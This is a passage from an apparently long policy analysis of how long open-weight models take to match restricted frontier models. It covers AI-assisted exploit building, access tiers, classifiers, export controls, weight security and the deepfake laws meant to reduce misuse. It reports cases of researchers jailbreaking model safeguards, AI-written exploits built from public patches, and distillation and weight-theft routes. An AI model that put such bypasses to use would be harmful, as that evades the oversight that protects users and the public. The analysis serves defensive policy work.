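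VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and it doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested. But the number would also be low if the programme had worked, because its purpose is to get flaws repaired before anyone exploits them.

In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. But only two months had passed, and the industry normally allows 90 days before publishing a flaw. Secrecy was also partly unavoidable, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Anthropic now posts a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that the company hasn't altered the record.

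### Why reporting and fixing are slow

A model can report possible flaws much faster than people can check them. The analysis *GLM-5.3* cites an extreme case from the CyberGym paper, in which 759 crashes led to nine confirmed new flaws. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

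Skipping the checks leaves maintainers to do them. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the code library curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. He confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Some maintainers of other projects asked Anthropic to slow down.

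Paid staff patch their own code much faster. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws, about 100 a day. They used Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. The comparison is rough because their flaws may have been easier to fix, but it suggests that many defenders need people to write fixes more than they need early access to the best model.

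It is harder to tell from Z.ai's figures how many flaws were fixed. On 18 August, its ledger listed 2,436 findings by its GLM models, of which it had disclosed 53 and kept 2,383 under embargo. Some of the embargoed flaws may already have had patches. But Z.ai was about to publish a model that could probably find many of them again, which would make any unfixed ones easier for attackers to discover.

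### Fixes that users haven't installed

Releasing a fix can briefly increase the danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this on Firefox using GLM-5.3. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the repaired version reaches users. The model built a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only what was public when each version came out. The attacker could read a file on a user's computer if the user simply visited a web page.

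The fastest success took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but an attacker starting from nothing would pay more. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation and early tests. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome without success, though they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on another, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

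Closed models had shown a similar ability earlier. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits for eight of 18 recent Firefox patches. A new version of Firefox contains many fixes and an attacker needs only one suitable starting point, so this result doesn't mean GLM-5.3 is the better model.

Firefox is a hard case for optimists because Mozilla was among the programme's most successful partners. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that cheap discovery removes the attacker's long-term advantage, since defenders can find the same flaws. That may prove right over several years, but until then, each repair is followed by a short period in which attackers can try to exploit the flaw before users receive the update.

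Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, much more often than most software, but a model that needs less than two days can often finish before the next update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then delivering them faster. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument from Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can work out a secret flaw from small public clues. Secrecy will be hardest for open-source projects, because they normally develop fixes in public.

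### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai let selected partners use GLM-5.3 during the roughly two weeks between announcing the model on 14 August and releasing its weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also offered to audit selected open-source projects.

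Maintainers take about two weeks to fix one serious flaw, so a two-week delay leaves no time to install the fix. Defenders who first heard of the danger on 14 August could therefore finish very little. But others had been working since April, and the delay extended their head start. At three fixes a day, maintainers had time to release around 45 more open-source patches before the weights came out.

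The work on safeguards probably achieved less. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release, and Anthropic's researchers later bypassed the safeguards easily. Z.ai would have gained more by spending the two weeks on its backlog of embargoed flaws, or by waiting until maintainers had fixed the worst of them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

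The delay may matter more as a precedent. If other open developers adopt the practice and allow three months instead of two weeks, maintainers could finish many more repairs. A competitor that publishes sooner would undo much of that benefit.

### Voices and faces

A software company can repair millions of copies of a program with one update, but defending against cloned voices and swapped faces means changing habits and procedures, because no update can change how people recognise a voice. Banks have to replace voice recognition, and companies have to stop accepting a video call as sufficient authority for a large payment. A rule that staff must confirm transfers by calling a known number might have stopped the fraud that cost Arup HK$200 million.

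Bernardi and colleagues list possible responses to fake election media. Governments can criminalise interference, and social networks can check that accounts belong to real people. Public campaigns, labels showing where a recording came from, and detection tools can help voters avoid being fooled. If deception succeeds anyway, officials can investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the election.

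Few of these measures require access to the model. Access helps developers of detection tools, but a bank can start replacing its voice check after hearing a convincing sample. For most defenders, an early and specific public warning is therefore more useful than being approved to test the model. Defenders got such a warning from the withheld voice models, though OpenAI was still urging banks to act on it more than a year after VALL-E.

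Sexual deepfakes fit the test badly. A person can do almost nothing in advance to prevent someone from misusing an ordinary photograph. Websites can prepare to remove the images, and legislators can pass laws to punish those who make them, but much of the value of a delay is the abuse it prevents in the meantime. A delay has this benefit even if nobody uses the time to prepare, provided abusers don't already have a comparable tool.

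### What excluded users lose

Glasswing later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but most companies that attackers might target remained outside. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* objects that nobody drawing up a list of a few hundred approved organisations can predict who will be attacked next. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards on leading American models blocked their use in the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. The obstacle there was refusals rather than a waiting list, but both leave a defender unable to use the model.

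In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that governments should prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos on a desktop computer, and calls keeping such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He is probably right about where things are heading, but the debate wasn't yet moot in late June, because no open model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits for another two months. At the average pace, maintainers would have released about 200 open-source fixes in that time.

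Staging is most clearly worthwhile when the first users control the software that needs repair and can update it quickly, as with cloud companies and browser makers. Volunteer projects can benefit too, if somebody pays people to check reports and write patches. Staging is much harder to justify for devices that their owners rarely update, because the head start will probably end before the devices get the repairs.

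The disadvantage to excluded users also grows over time. During the first weeks, they go without a tool that attackers don't have either. Once an open equivalent is available, the developer can't stop attackers from using it, and a waiting list mainly inconveniences legitimate users. OpenAI withheld both the full GPT-2 and general access to DALL-E 2 beyond that point. A developer can avoid this by setting an end date at the start and bringing it forward if an open model catches up sooner.

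## Limits on access, and controls that outlast them

Limits on a closed model don't affect someone who has downloaded an equally capable one. Other controls can still reduce harm because they act on the data a model learns from, the sites that distribute it, the apps people build on it, or the people who misuse it.

### Trusted users and filtered requests

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access, which depend on how much OpenAI knows about the customer.

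| Level | Who gets it | What the model will do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Any customer | General work, with the standard filters |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted defenders | Most defensive work, such as analysing malware and testing fixes |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, including defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised test attacks, under closer checks and monitoring |

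In OpenAI's example, a user asks for code that demonstrates a published flaw. The standard model refuses and offers safer help, the model at the second access level writes the demonstration, and only the model at the third will run it against a live system. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and doesn't expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. An approved account would therefore be worth stealing, so OpenAI requires approved users to have phishing-resistant logins.

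Anthropic asks for government identification and a live selfie before it unlocks some features, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. These checks make it harder for a banned user to return, but they leave large gaps, since criminals already sell AI accounts to one another and a genuine passport is little evidence of what its owner plans to do.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check Fable's exchanges with users. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer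 than 5% of sessions. It accepted that the classifiers would catch many harmless requests, especially in biology, so that it could release the model sooner.

Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous tasks, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually. Other companies' safeguards were weaker. The safety group Far.ai found hundreds of different universal jailbreaks that got past the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

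The developer of a closed model can fix a filter once it learns of a jailbreak, so monitoring matters as much as the filter. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, which lets it link requests that look harmless individually but suspicious together. The policy is unpopular with businesses that don't want an outside company to store their data.

A developer can also sell a model's results without giving customers the model. Since August, business customers have been able to get their code scanned by Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. That is probably right, though a detailed report of an unrepaired flaw could also help an attacker. The service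 is meant for code the customer owns, but ownership is hard to verify for open-source programs, which anyone can copy.

By late November, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to the newer Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Applications are fairer than invitations, but Anthropic still chooses whom to admit. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

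### Guarding the weights and the outputs

All of these limits fail if somebody steals the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND list 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the servers, and define five levels of security against increasingly capable thieves.

Because model weights are far larger than the answers sent to customers, a company can slow theft by capping how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At ten megabits a second, copying out files as large as GLM-5.3's 756 gigabytes would take a week, which gives the security team time to notice.

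Defences against distillation protect the model's outputs. When Fable's classifiers flag an attempt, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the copier trains on a weaker model's answers. Anthropic has not published how many attempts the classifiers catch. Its accusations against Alibaba cover May to July, so large-scale copying evidently continued around Fable's launch, though the published total doesn't separate copying of Fable from copying of older models.

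### The US order of June 2026

Three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to them (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

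| Date in June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 | The Commerce Department issues its order |
| 13 | Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 to subscribers |
| 16 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 | The department allows Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| 30 | The department lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg (2026) that the department had sent the letter. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026).

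The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, then gave the same tasks to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that all eight models tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

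The department first let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later, it lifted the controls completely. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming more often.

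The order's legal basis was doubtful. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented. US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code. The department had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call an answer from the model a release of technology. The department might have replied that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. A company sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

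### What GLM-5.2's timing shows

Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 the day after the order and published the weights three days later under a permissive licence (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Nobody can train a model of that size in a day, and there is no public evidence that Z.ai changed its schedule because of the order. The timing does not prove that the order was futile or that it prompted the release.

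GLM-5.2 did not replace what the order took away, because it was far behind even the older Mythos Preview at building exploits. Foreign users also kept access to Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, which did better than GLM-5.2 in the Japanese tests.

GLM-5.2 did let people work without supervision. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that the safety group SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

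A longer ban on foreign access would have lost most of its effect on exploit building by late August, about 11 weeks after the order, when GLM-5.3 became downloadable. That model came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. The ban could have mattered for longer with long autonomous attacks, which no open model had matched by early December.

### What a restriction adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already make possible. The same reasoning applies to restrictions:

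harm prevented = (monthly harm with access − monthly harm without it) × months until an open equivalent

Suppose criminals would break into 100 companies a month with a new model and 80 with the tools they already have. Restricting the model for five months would prevent 20 break-ins a month, or 100 in total. If existing tools were just as good, the restriction would prevent none, no matter how dangerous the model looked in a test.

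Anthropic's defence of Fable rests on this argument, since the reported jailbreak gave users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. Its proposed scale rates jailbreaks first by how much they add to what existing tools can do, then by how many tasks they unlock, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the technique. Aspen Digital argues more broadly that restrictions will become less effective as open models catch up, and that the US government should concentrate on giving defenders tools, training and help with repairs.

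Limits on access can still slow misuse when alternatives exist, because an alternative rarely suits every abuser equally well. Moving to an open model costs money and takes skill. Customers of closed services also leave records, which is why some criminals avoid those services. Even a short delay gives maintainers time to release more fixes.

Grok is the clearest example of how restricting a feature can reduce misuse even when similar tools already exist. Judged only by capability, the chatbot added nothing to existing deepfake tools, but it led to a large number of new images, and output fell once X restricted the feature. Estimates of marginal risk therefore have to account for how many people would actually use the alternatives.

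If every developer compares its new model with the last one published, the baseline also moves with each release, and each step can look small while the total risk keeps growing. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, instead proposes common standards under which developers could publish weights only to the extent that they had shown release was safe. For now, one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one.

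### Changing the model before release

Once weights are public, filters on a website no longer help, so any protection has to be in the weights. The simplest approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them without text related to biological weapons. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on such text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. Filtering caused no measurable loss of ability in other subjects.

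The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the question, so an abuser who can find the right documents can get around much of the protection. The models were also small, and a larger one may be able to work out more of what was filtered out.

Filtering training data works better for dangerous knowledge than for dangerous skills. A developer can leave out papers on particular pathogens, but a model that programs well already knows most of what it needs to exploit software. Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.3's exploit writing through practice after the main training. Image models are an intermediate case. Filtering out sexual pictures, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0, makes a model worse at producing them, but fine-tuning can restore the ability.

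Tamper-resistant training tries to make harmful fine-tuning fail. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model and adjusts the weights *W* to maximise

*U*(*W*) − *λ* · *H*(*A*(*W*))

*U* is the model's usefulness, *A*(*W*) is the model's weights after the simulated attack, *H* is how well the attacked model performs harmful tasks, and *λ* sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for safety. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported that models trained this way withstood many attacks that broke earlier safeguards.

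Qi, Wei and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to an attack could defeat tamper-resistance methods that had looked durable in their developers' tests. Developers have to anticipate every kind of attack, because an attacker with the weights can keep trying in private. At present, tamper resistance is best treated as a way to make misuse harder.

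A developer can also test its own model by fine-tuning it for misuse before publishing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, training a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The copy was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which OpenAI took as evidence that release would add little risk. This is a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses harmful requests, though it doesn't account for better training methods that others develop later.

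### Sites, apps and payments

Most people who make sexual deepfakes depend on somebody else's website or app. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 "undressing" sites and found that they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 of them, and 54 used Google's login system. A few large companies could therefore disrupt most of this trade by enforcing their own terms.

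Under pressure from its payment providers, Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, banned models that generate images of real people in May 2025. The ban removed these models from where most users looked, but 404 Media later found that people had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Mr. Deepfakes, a leading site for deepfake pornography, also closed in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it.

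Search engines can make fake sexual content harder to find. Google said in 2024 that changes to its ranking had cut people's exposure to explicit images by over 70% in searches for such content about named individuals. The figure is Google's own and measures what searchers saw, not how many images people made.

App stores have rules against undressing apps, but enforcement has been poor. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found 55 apps that could digitally undress people in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Some were general image editors that advertised a harmless purpose, so reviewers have to test apps as well as read their descriptions.

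None of this stops someone who already has a model on a home computer. It mainly reduces casual abuse, and the Grok episode suggests that casual users can produce an enormous number of images.

### Laws on sexual deepfakes

| Place | What the law covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent | May 2025 |
| United States | Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request | May 2026 |
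| United Kingdom | A crime to share intimate deepfakes of adults without consent | January 2024 |
| United Kingdom | A crime to make them or ask someone else to | February 2026 |
| European Union | Member states must criminalise making and publicly sharing them where serious harm is likely | By June 2027 |
| European Union | A ban on AI systems for making them, agreed in May 2026 | Due from 2 December 2026 |

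The American provisions come from the Take It Down Act, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces against platforms. The Act covers publication and threats to publish, so it doesn't apply to someone who makes an image and keeps it, or to the developer of an undressing app. The British law on making images covers the person who makes an image and keeps it. The British government also put bans on undressing tools and on AI tools designed to produce child abuse images into its Crime and Policing Bill, along with a 48-hour removal duty.

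The EU's ban on tools, an amendment to its AI Act, will be easiest to apply to a company that sells an undressing service and much harder to apply to an anonymous programmer who adapts a general image model. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, already requires platforms to act on reports of illegal material, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

A takedown duty begins only after someone finds and reports the image. At the rate estimated for Grok, about 400,000 sexualized images of women could appear within 48 hours. Removal still limits how far an image spreads, which matters greatly to the person in it, but it works best alongside limits on the service that produces the images.

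### Matching controls to the lag

| Time until an open equivalent | Controls that can work in that time |
|---|---|
| Weeks | Repairing filters, closing accounts, warning defenders, patching software that updates itself |
| Four to seven months | Trusted-user tiers, early access for defenders, weight security, defences against distillation |
| A year or more | New legislation, replacing voice checks, common standards for publishing weights |
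| None | Platform and payment rules, takedown duties, prosecution of abusers |

Identity checks take time to set up, so they help only if a developer has them ready before it releases a model. If similar tools became widely available within weeks, a company would barely have finished vetting its first customers. Security teams also need several months to use their access to get fixes installed, which is why limiting access to vetted users works well against hacking but does little against voice cloning.

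On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause of a few months fits the current lag for language models. Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its developer's safeguards. That is true of Anthropic's own models, but it will stop being true of the capability once another developer publishes an equivalent model without safeguards.

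Laws take years to pass and take effect. The Take It Down Act came seven and a half years after the first Reddit deepfakes, and platforms then had another year to prepare. At that pace, a law aimed at a particular model would usually arrive after an open equivalent was already available. But a ban on publishing sexual images without consent applies whichever model made them, so it doesn't need rewriting each time a better model comes out.

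Data filtering has to happen before training, often before anyone has demonstrated the capability it is meant to prevent. It therefore makes most sense for developers who already intend to publish their weights. It also needs wide adoption, since one capable model trained on unfiltered data gives abusers an alternative.
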